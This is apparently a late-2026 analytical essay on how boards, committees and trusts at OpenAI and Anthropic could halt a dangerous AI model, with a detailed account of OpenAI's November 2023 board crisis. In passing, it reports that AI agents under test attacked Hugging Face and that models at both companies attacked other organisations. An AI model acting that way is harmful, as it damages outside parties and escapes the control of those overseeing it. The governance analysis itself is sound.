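Anthropic's best argument for discretion is that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. OpenAI's experience supports this. Its 2025 framework focused on release and large-scale internal use, and its monitoring did not cover every training and test run in which models used tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so a company that had followed the 2025 rules exactly could have missed the danger.

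Anthropic also argues that if one developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the world could end up less safe.

Discretion leaves outsiders with little to hold the company to. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and says that third parties would ideally judge whether developers' arguments are adequate. Until they do, the company judges its own. It also revises its rules often, and issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for both automated research and novel biological and chemical weapons. Some of these changes may be improvements, but a director who wants to enforce a threshold needs to know that it won't change while a model is approaching it.

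A board can fix the procedure in advance while letting its experts update the tests freely as the science changes. It can require a named signer, a deadline, and a pause whenever the evidence is inconclusive at that deadline. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already works this way for security alarms. The board should also control changes to the procedure. At OpenAI, proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the same process as a release, so the chief executive has the final say on them unless the board steps in.

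## Placing the power to stop outside management

OpenAI and Anthropic give some power over safety to people who do not run the business. At OpenAI, a committee of directors can order the company not to release a model. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board but leaves nearly all decisions to the directors. The strength of either arrangement against a determined chief executive depends on details such as vacant board seats and tie-breaking rules.

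### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, shortly after the company began training its next frontier model. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, according to OpenAI (2024). Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Altman and people who worked for him therefore held six of the nine places until Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, joined as the tenth member in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

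In September 2024 OpenAI rebuilt its Safety and Security Committee as a committee of outside directors. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman stayed. Bret Taylor left, as did Sam Altman, the chief executive, who had sat on the committee reviewing his own decisions. OpenAI said its executives would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns. But it was unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

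In its October 2025 recapitalisation, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and kept it under the control of the nonprofit, which was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had been investigating the plan and agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments about how OpenAI would govern itself.

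Under those commitments, the committee is part of the Foundation's board and oversees safety and security throughout OpenAI Group. It can require protective measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Management therefore can't avoid these measures by showing that a model complies with the Preparedness Framework.

The commitments are less clear about the other kinds of halt. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, but halting a release is the strongest measure the commitments name. A chief executive who wanted to continue a training run could argue that the committee has no power to stop it. The power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test.

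As directors of a charity, the committee's members do not have to weigh safety against profit. OpenAI also agreed that, on safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the balancing of interests that Delaware law normally requires of a public benefit corporation's directors. An investor who sued over a halt would have to argue that it did not serve the mission, which would be hard to show if the model was dangerous.

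The OpenAI Foundation still has money at stake. It owned about 26% of OpenAI Group after the recapitalisation, and that stake funds its charitable work. A long halt that lowered the company's value would shrink the Foundation's budget for projects such as medical research. Its directors might sincerely believe that a release serves the mission partly because it would help fund those projects.

Membership is the committee's weakest point. The Foundation's board appoints the committee and also chooses its own new directors. When the recapitalisation took effect, that board had eight members, including Altman, and all of them except Kolter were also directors of OpenAI Group. Kolter can attend the Group board's meetings as an observer. Because he is not a Group director, he does not have to answer for the company's revenue, but the colleagues who could replace him as chair do.

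Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the committee has ever used its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company met certain conditions. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed one, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee reviewed, delayed and stopped each year without revealing anything about the models. Until it does, the committee fails the part of Rosenbacke and colleagues' test that requires someone to have used or tried out the stop.

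A committee also needs to hear about a release in time to stop it. The Preparedness Framework lets management approve a release without telling the committee first. The briefings OpenAI promised in 2024 cover only "major" models, so someone has to decide which models qualify. The simplest remedy would be a rule that no model above the High threshold goes on sale until the committee has confirmed in writing that it has seen the evidence.

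OpenAI can ask the attorneys general to change its commitments to them, but it can't rewrite those commitments on its own, as it can its safety framework. One expert told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it harder to list on the stock market at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes. He was guessing, and OpenAI has since delayed its plans to list. If it does ask, the attorneys general should be more reluctant to give up the committee's power to halt a release than any other commitment.

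### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts indirectly, by electing board members. In 2023, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described it as five people with no financial interest in the company who would elect a growing part of the board and eventually a majority. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so under the published rules neither the chief executive nor the investors choose them.

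According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, the trust gained its majority on the board on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October. The board therefore had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders for at least four months, while both Anthropic and OpenAI were dealing with models that had attacked other organisations.

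Anthropic published the details of its new structure on 26 October in its S-1, the registration statement a US company files before selling shares to the public. The structure has five classes of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*; NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake? |
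|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between all holders | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
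| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the shareholder vote, enough to decide almost everything that shareholders vote on, including who fills the three board seats that don't belong to the trust. That percentage wouldn't fall if Anthropic issued more stock or the founders gave away nearly all their other shares. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders, so the investors would decide. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

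The Class A holders are therefore almost powerless with their 49.9% as long as the founders agree. Amazon and Google can't press for a release through a shareholder vote because their Class N shares have no votes, although a buyer unconnected with them would get voting shares. The Public Benefit Fund's shares, about 5% of the company, also have no votes, so management can't use them to increase its voting power. Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, and they expire together with Class F, according to thezvi.

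The trust's Class T share has no expiry date and lets the trust elect four of the seven directors. However, Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that one of the four seats needs additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats by itself, one short of a majority. If whoever must approve the fourth director refuses, the seat could stay empty, and the board would be evenly split again.

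Anthropic's trust has little direct say over models. Its trustees choose directors and give advice. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described the trust as able to block important decisions, but it was written before Anthropic filed the trust agreement.

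Sharma identifies one exception, in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' AI already creates, the trust and the board must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This requirement is narrower than the "veto points" that thezvi described in version 3.0 of the policy, but it covers the argument that executives are most likely to use in a race. Its obvious weakness is that the trust's approval is not needed if the chief executive says the model is safe in its own right. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision.

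The charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. As loops observes, this gives the trust time to act through its directors. A similar requirement to notify the trust before releasing a model would add little burden, and the trustees would not have to learn of a launch from the directors they elected.

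### If the trust's directors want a halt and the chief executive refuses

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, plans to release it in two weeks. The directors the trust elected have read the test results and want to withhold the model for three months. Amodei believes the existing safeguards are adequate and the delay would only help rivals.

The directors need a board meeting. The board's chair is Daniela Amodei, who is also the company's president, a founder and the chief executive's sister, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Under Delaware's default rule, a quorum is a majority of all board seats, or four of seven. Four directors elected by the trust can therefore hold a valid meeting without the others. If one of their seats is empty, the other three directors can prevent a vote by not attending.

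If the meeting goes ahead, the result depends on whether the trust has filled its seats and whether its directors agree.

| Situation | For the halt | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four of the trust's directors want the halt | 4 | 3 | The halt passes |
| One of the four sides with the chief executive | 3 | 4 | The halt fails |
| One of the trust's seats is empty | 3 | 3 | The halt fails for lack of a majority |
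| One of the trust's seats is empty, but one of the other directors wants the halt | 4 | 2 | The halt passes |

A tie leaves management free to release the model. If the board decided in advance that every release needs its approval, a tie would block the release instead. But the charter before the listing let the chief executive break ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If that rule still applies, he could approve his own release with three directors against him. The board could prevent this by excluding safety decisions from the tie-break rule.

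The trust can respond to a tie by filling the empty board seat and to a defection by replacing the director, but either may take time. Only four of the five trustee seats are filled, so the trustees could also split two against two. Nor can the trustees tell a director how to vote. Directors elected by the trust owe the same duties as the rest of the board and could lawfully agree with the chief executive.

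If the halt passes by four votes to three and Amodei still refuses to carry it out, the trust can't dismiss him. An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that this would remain so even after the trust had elected most of the board. The same four directors could dismiss him, however. If only three of them voted, the result would be a tie that he could not break, and he would stay unless he had to abstain because the vote concerned his own job.

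Dismissing him as chief executive would not remove him from the board, because the founders elect his seat and only they could take it away. His most obvious replacement would be the president, but she is another founder and might refuse as well. The four directors would need to have another successor ready.

The board could avoid much of this by acting before there is a dispute. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee that helps the board oversee the company's models. The board could give this committee the power to pause a release or a training run on its own. If directors in the trust's seats made up most of the committee, they could order a pause without winning a vote of the full board. Taking the power back would require a majority of the board, so the chief executive's allies could not do it with three votes out of six (provided he could not break the tie). The board should make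 this change while all four of the trust's seats are filled.

### What the founders could do next

The founders can't use their Class F share to remove the trust's directors, because only the trust can do that. But they can try to get rid of the trust, which takes the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. If they succeeded, they would probably elect the whole board through their Class F share, and the new directors could release the model at their next meeting.

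How hard this would be depends partly on which votes count. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards the shareholder majority, that vote is a formality, since the founders must already be unanimous. If it does not count, they would have to win over employees or outside investors, because they own only roughly 10% of the company. The prospectus gives them about 1.7 billion Class A shares, twice the Public Benefit Fund's 847 million, which are about 5% of the company.

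Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, and thezvi both say that founders and employees could together overcome the trust. That would fit a vote in which the employees' Class E shares count. Such an alliance could form quickly, because the employees also own a lot of ordinary stock and would lose money if a halt lowered its price.

The unanimity requirement protects the trust, because any one of the seven founders can save it by refusing to sign. A model frightening enough to divide the board may well divide the founders too. The vote also takes time, and the model stays off the market meanwhile. Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting, although a company's charter may allow shareholders to consent in writing without a meeting. If the trust's directors ordered a three-month halt, they might lose the trust and still gain several weeks of testing.

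Investors used to have more power over Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who helped design the trust, described a "failsafe" that let a supermajority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) objected that outsiders could not judge this arrangement without knowing the size of the supermajority, and that Amazon and Google might own enough stock to reach it easily. If NPR's account of the new terms is right, each founder can now veto ending the trust, and Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares. That would make the trust safer from investors than its critics feared, but more dependent on the founders.

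There is a reasonable case for keeping some way to end the trust. The trustees choose one another, have no money in the company and answer to no voters, so someone would need to be able to stop them if they began appointing incompetent directors or used their position for political ends. But the founders can also use a vote to end the trust when the trustees are doing exactly what Anthropic set them up to do. A six-month wait between the vote and the end of the trust would deal with bad trustees almost as well, and would make the vote too slow to help get a particular model released.

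If the founders or executives ignore the trust agreement, for instance by refusing to seat a director the trust has elected, the trustees, Anthropic and the founders' holding company can all sue to enforce it. Other shareholders can do so only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them until the case ends. Sharma, who took these terms from the filed agreement, points out that they do not limit shareholders' other legal rights.

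The 10% rule excludes nearly everyone. Anthropic is worth more than $1 trillion, so even if only half of that were in shares that count, a group would need over $50 billion of stock. Nobody who first bought shares in the November 2026 offering can qualify before November 2027. By contrast, $2 million of stock is enough to sue the directors of a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance its interests. The trust's survival in court therefore depends mainly on the trustees. They should secure their own lawyers and enough money for a long case now, because the company they might have to sue should not control either.

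### Is the trust independent enough?

Tallarita told NPR that if the trust's directors wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could join forces and "neutralize their control rights". He also expects that when a safety decision hurts profits, the stock price will fall and investors will press the company to change course. The founders can ignore that pressure in a vote because they hold a majority, but they may find it harder to ignore as owners of more than $20 billion of stock each, or as employers of people who are paid partly in shares.

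Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the trust and the founders agreed on this, which helped, and that they believed at the time that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals. The episode is evidence that Anthropic's leaders can withhold a valuable model, but it is almost no evidence of the trust's power to overrule management, because the trust didn't have to overrule anyone.

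He is more positive about public benefit status because it frees directors from having to sell to the highest bidder. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), he argues that Twitter's directors, for example, would have had to accept Musk's very high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner.

Another worry is that the trustees may lack expertise in AI safety. Thezvi thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the trustees' backgrounds support this view. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist who advises the government on security. They could stand up to a chief executive, and Bernanke made unpopular decisions under far more public pressure than most directors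 face. But none of them has made a career in AI research. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control.

The trustees may not need to judge a model themselves, since they only elect directors, but someone in the chain of oversight does. In October, the trust's three directors were Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell. If Amodei told them that a worrying test result had an innocent explanation, they would have trouble contradicting him. Toner and McCauley had the same problem at OpenAI. The trust could fill its next vacancy with someone who has spent years testing frontier models.

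After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, investors and customers feared that Anthropic's directors might also suddenly dismiss their chief executive. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them this could not happen, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the trust's design, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim, but she thought a similar crisis was possible. She was right that the mechanics allow one, because once the trust has four directors, they can dismiss Amodei by a simple majority.

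Making the trust's power slower and more indirect reduces the risk that the trust wrecks the company by mistake, but also makes that power less useful when a dangerous model is two weeks from release. Anthropic has mostly chosen stability over the ability to act quickly. That is sensible if its founders are the people most likely to call a halt, but a poor choice if they need to be stopped themselves.

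Anthropic now argues that its founders are the safeguard. Its S-1 describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They have stayed together since they left OpenAI, and none of them can cast the controlling vote alone. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which reduces what they personally gain from a launch. On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure.

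The founders' record supports this to some extent, and their control protects a halt that they support. No investor could vote them out for missing a revenue target. But people who have worked together for years and share the same beliefs about AI are likely to make the same mistakes. For example, they believe that safety depends on careful companies staying at the frontier, and that belief can justify releasing almost any model if a rival is close behind. The trust was supposed to correct for this, but it can do so only when all its seats are filled, its directors agree, and at least one founder is willing to let them win.

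Its influence should grow as the founders leave. When the Class F share lapses, they will lose control of general votes. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic will then have a staggered board, with only some of the seats up for election each year. This makes a quick takeover by shareholders harder. But three founders are enough to keep the share in force, so it might not lapse for decades, and Anthropic expects AI to become extremely powerful much sooner.

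### Companies where the founders hold the votes

Neither Meta nor Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has a body like the trust or OpenAI's committee with its own power to stop a model. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet through shares that carry ten votes each. The founders of either company could therefore replace a board that halted a model against their wishes.

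Founder control can also make a halt very easy. If Zuckerberg decided to withhold a model, no shareholder could overrule him, and he would not need to persuade a trust or a committee. The danger is that warnings have no effect unless he accepts them. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject at its annual meetings. Those shareholders could call for a vote but had no way to win it. Anthropic's public investors are in much the same position, except that four of the company's seven directors answer to someone other than the founders.

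## Acting against a chief executive: OpenAI's board in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Unlike the shareholders who challenged Meta's management, the directors who voted against him had a majority of the votes that counted. But by the following Wednesday he had the job back, and most of those directors were leaving the board.

The case is weak evidence that no board can stop an AI company, though people often cite it as proof. The directors removed an executive but did not order OpenAI to withdraw a model or pause a training run, and Emmett Shear, whom they chose to run the company, was interested in continuing to commercialise its technology. If the directors had won, ChatGPT would probably have kept running as before. The crisis is much better evidence of how a company can react when its board removes a popular chief executive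 without warning or a full explanation.

### Why four votes were enough

OpenAI was then a charity that controlled a business. Microsoft and other investors owned stakes in the business, but the charity's directors decided who ran it. In announcing its chief executive's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the charity as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and said that its independent directors held no equity.

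The charity's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director by signing a document, without a meeting or notice. The directors who wanted Altman gone therefore did not have to warn him or Greg Brockman, the board's chair, who was also OpenAI's president and Altman's ally.

Three other directors had already left, reducing the board to six. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a deposition in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

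| Director in November 2023 | Main job | Vote on the dismissal | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | For | Lost his seat |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | For | Kept his seat |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | For | Lost her seat |
| Helen Toner | Policy researcher at Georgetown University | For | Lost her seat |
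| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Took no part | Got his job back, and his seat in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president | Took no part | Got his job back, but not his seat |

Four is the smallest majority on a six-member board, so Altman would have stayed if any one of the four had refused to sign. Once all four had signed, nobody could overrule them.

### How the directors prepared

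The effort began when Sutskever took his worries about Altman to Toner. Toner testified at the trial that there was "no single cause" and described a pattern in Altman's behaviour that involved his honesty and his resistance to board oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

The three independent directors (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner) then wanted evidence. Sutskever thought D'Angelo was most likely the one who asked him for screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo to the independent directors in a disappearing e-mail because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman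 would "find a way to make [the discussions about removing him] disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

The secrecy protected the plan, but it also meant that hardly anyone tested the evidence. The memo named people the directors might want to question, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had questioned them, and he had not spoken to several of them himself. For example, he wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who said she had heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but he never asked Lightcap about it.

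One allegation in the memo was that Altman had misled Murati about whether OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model had to go before the joint safety board. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he had known this only at second hand, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati has now backed the allegation under oath. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the lawyers had cleared the model to skip the review, and she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The directors could have asked her and the lawyers in 2023 for signed statements to show the staff as evidence.

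Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. The directors may also have worried about losing their majority. In October, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported it. Without her, the other three would still have outvoted Altman and Brockman, but the plan would have ended if any one of the three had changed their mind.

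The lack of a committed successor did more damage than the thin evidence. The directors named Murati interim chief executive in the same document that dismissed Altman, which all four signed on 16 November. But Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports Toner's testimony that Murati told them she did not want the role unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could do that herself, by telling her colleagues what she had told the board. Murati and the board were each waiting for the other to justify the dismissal. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that this depended on her.

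### From dismissal to reinstatement

Around midday on Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Altman asked what he could do to help, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. The board announced the firing within the hour. It accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", without giving an example, and predicted a "seamless transition" to Murati. The directors had also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay as president. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including the director of research.

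By Saturday the board was discussing Altman's return. According to news reports at the time, the directors agreed in principle to resign, then let a deadline pass. At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would betray its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but was sure this was not such a case.

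After dismissing the chief executive, the directors also spoke to Anthropic that weekend about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner disputes this and says she did not bring about the call. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

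On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati was by then trying to rehire them, using the authority the board had given her two days earlier. D'Angelo looked for new directors whom both sides could accept, but Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected his proposal. The board then issued a statement defending its decision, saying that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati refused to sign the statement.

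That night the directors replaced Murati with Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. Two other technology executives had reportedly turned the job down. At about 2.30 on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask which way things were going, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." When he asked about sending the board a letter from employees, she told him it would make no difference. She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of work).

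By the end of Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Murati's name came first. Sutskever, one of the four remaining directors, also signed, and later testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. The other three directors had not changed sides and still had a majority, but they had almost nobody left to carry out their decisions.

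The two sides settled on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman was back in his job by the next day. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair of a new board with the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Altman had insisted that every director who voted against him should go, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman returned without board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Fortune (2023) reported that on 29 November OpenAI made his return official and Altman confirmed that Sutskever would not be a director.

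### What the sworn evidence corrects

Early explanations of the dismissal often centred on dangerous technology. There were rumours that a research breakthrough called Q* had alarmed the board, and Fortune (2024) wrote that Sutskever had warned that Altman paid too little attention to AI's risks. The evidence in Musk's lawsuit mostly points to concerns about lying and management instead. Sutskever's memo, which he confirmed at the trial in May 2026, was about lying and its effect on the executives. Murati said her concerns were "completely management related".

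The evidence also shows that Murati, who had publicly backed Altman's return, had supplied most of the case against him. She testified that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She still supported his reinstatement because she feared the company would fall apart. In Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*, she blames the directors, whose handling of the dismissal "caused complete and utter chaos".

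The Wall Street Journal had reported that Sutskever expected the employees to cheer, but he said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. The directors might have learned otherwise from a few confidential conversations with senior researchers, though each conversation would have increased the risk of a leak.

Altman denies the central charge. He testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and attributed the dispute to misunderstandings, according to California Insider. When Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them, Altman disagreed, The Mendocino Voice reports.

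None of these witnesses is neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending their own votes, and Murati now runs a rival AI company. Sutskever's testimony is harder to dismiss because he confirmed a memo that embarrassed OpenAI's chief executive, despite having a good financial reason to play it down. He estimated his stake in the company at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

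The verdict does not help decide between them, because the jury found on 18 May 2026 only that Musk had sued too late. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge adopted the advisory jury's finding and dismissed his claims.

### What WilmerHale found

The closest thing to an official judgement is the review that Altman accepted as part of the settlement. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and in December 2023 hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. Gerut (2024) reported the outcome on 8 March 2024 in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*.

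WilmerHale attributed the board's decision to a loss of trust between Altman and the directors. According to OpenAI's published summary, the lawyers found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. They also found that the announcement of 17 November accurately gave the board's reasons. This means the directors had not hidden their motive, but it doesn't establish that what they said about Altman was true.

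The review was more critical of the board's methods, finding that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer. This seems at odds with the announcement, which had credited the board with "a deliberative review process". But according to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review found the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen some of the instability that followed.

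WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because few chief executives do anything so bad that a board must dismiss them. The published summary does not address the more important question of whether a reasonable board could have lost confidence in Altman.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning because OpenAI released only the summary. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board through the deal that reinstated Altman, so a finding that he should not have returned would have been awkward for them. Sutskever, who had little reason to flatter them, said he knew of nothing that cast doubt on their independence.

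WilmerHale's finding on motive is compatible with what the former directors have said since. They said they could not believe the chief executive they were supposed to supervise, including about safety reviews. They never claimed to have found a dangerous model, so they had no particular system to stop, and this made their decision much harder to explain.

### Why the board lost

Many people conclude that outside pressure will defeat any board that tries this. The directors had clear legal authority and a duty to put the mission first, but they still lost. If employees can leave together and a rich partner will hire them, directors can't stop the work even by letting the company collapse, because the same people will continue it elsewhere. This is the weakness in the remark that Sutskever attributed to Toner, since OpenAI's destruction would have served a safety purpose only if the research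 had ended too.

But the board held out through the weekend and hired Shear on Sunday night. It gave way only after its interim chief executive, one of its directors and most of the staff had turned against it. A board that kept the support of its interim chief executive and that director might have kept more of the staff's support too. One defeat doesn't show that every board would lose, particularly since this board had prepared so badly.

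Poor execution explains more of what happened. WilmerHale, Murati and Sutskever all criticised the process, though they had very different interests, and Altman also objected to how the board had handled his removal. The directors appointed a successor who would not defend them, and they gave employees no examples to support their accusation. Toner did not publicly explain their reasons in any detail until May 2024, long after most employees had made up their minds.

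The board's secrecy before the announcement was defensible, because Altman was a skilled negotiator and a slow inquiry would have given him time to win over a director. That reason no longer applied once he learned of his firing on Friday afternoon. The board could then have published a short list of dated events and offered to show employees the documents. It may have feared a defamation suit or wanted to protect Murati and other sources, but its four days of silence left Altman's supporters to explain what had happened.

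The directors may also have been wrong. If Altman's faults were ordinary management faults, the employees and investors who brought him back corrected a mistake, and we can learn little from the crisis about whether boards can enforce safety. The best evidence for this view is that Murati, who knew the allegations better than almost anyone, wanted him reinstated. But she said the company was at risk of falling apart, which is a reason to reverse the dismissal even if Altman deserved it. She also testified that he was not always candid with her.

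On the evidence now public, the board's loss of confidence in the chief executive was reasonable, but it is much less clear whether it justified dismissing him immediately. The directors had relied heavily on one executive's screenshots, and they could have tried smaller steps first, such as requiring the safety board's written approval before any release.

### If the board had named a danger

Sutskever's memo included a safety allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model that Altman had announced earlier that month. The directors could have responded by asking the joint safety board for its records on the model. If the safety board had not approved it, the directors could have ordered OpenAI to suspend access for 30 days while the safety board reviewed it, and published the order with their reason.

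Employees would have found this much harder to oppose. They would have kept their jobs and their chief executive, and a protest letter would have had to argue that OpenAI should skip its own safety review. Microsoft would have lost one product for a month but would still have known who ran its most important partner. Murati could have confirmed the central fact firsthand. If Altman had refused to carry out the order, the directors could have dismissed him for a reason anyone could understand.

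The plan could also have failed at the first step. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. If it had, the directors would have had no danger to name, and if they had announced one without checking, they would have lost credibility even faster than they did. A limited halt also would not have restored their trust in Altman, so they would have needed someone else to confirm that OpenAI had obeyed the order.

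A halt would also have had only a narrow majority on the board. With Altman and Brockman still voting, all four of the other directors would have had to support it, and Sutskever changed sides within three days. If he had done so during a halt, the vote to continue it would have been tied at three each. The directors could have avoided this by removing Altman and Brockman from the board but leaving both in their jobs, which was also the result of the settlement of 21 November.

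## Keeping the staff

A board that votes for a halt depends on employees to carry it out. Engineers have to shut down the training run, cancel the agents' credentials and check that nothing starts again. If the halt lasts for months, the company also needs people who can fix the model, and they are usually the people who built it.

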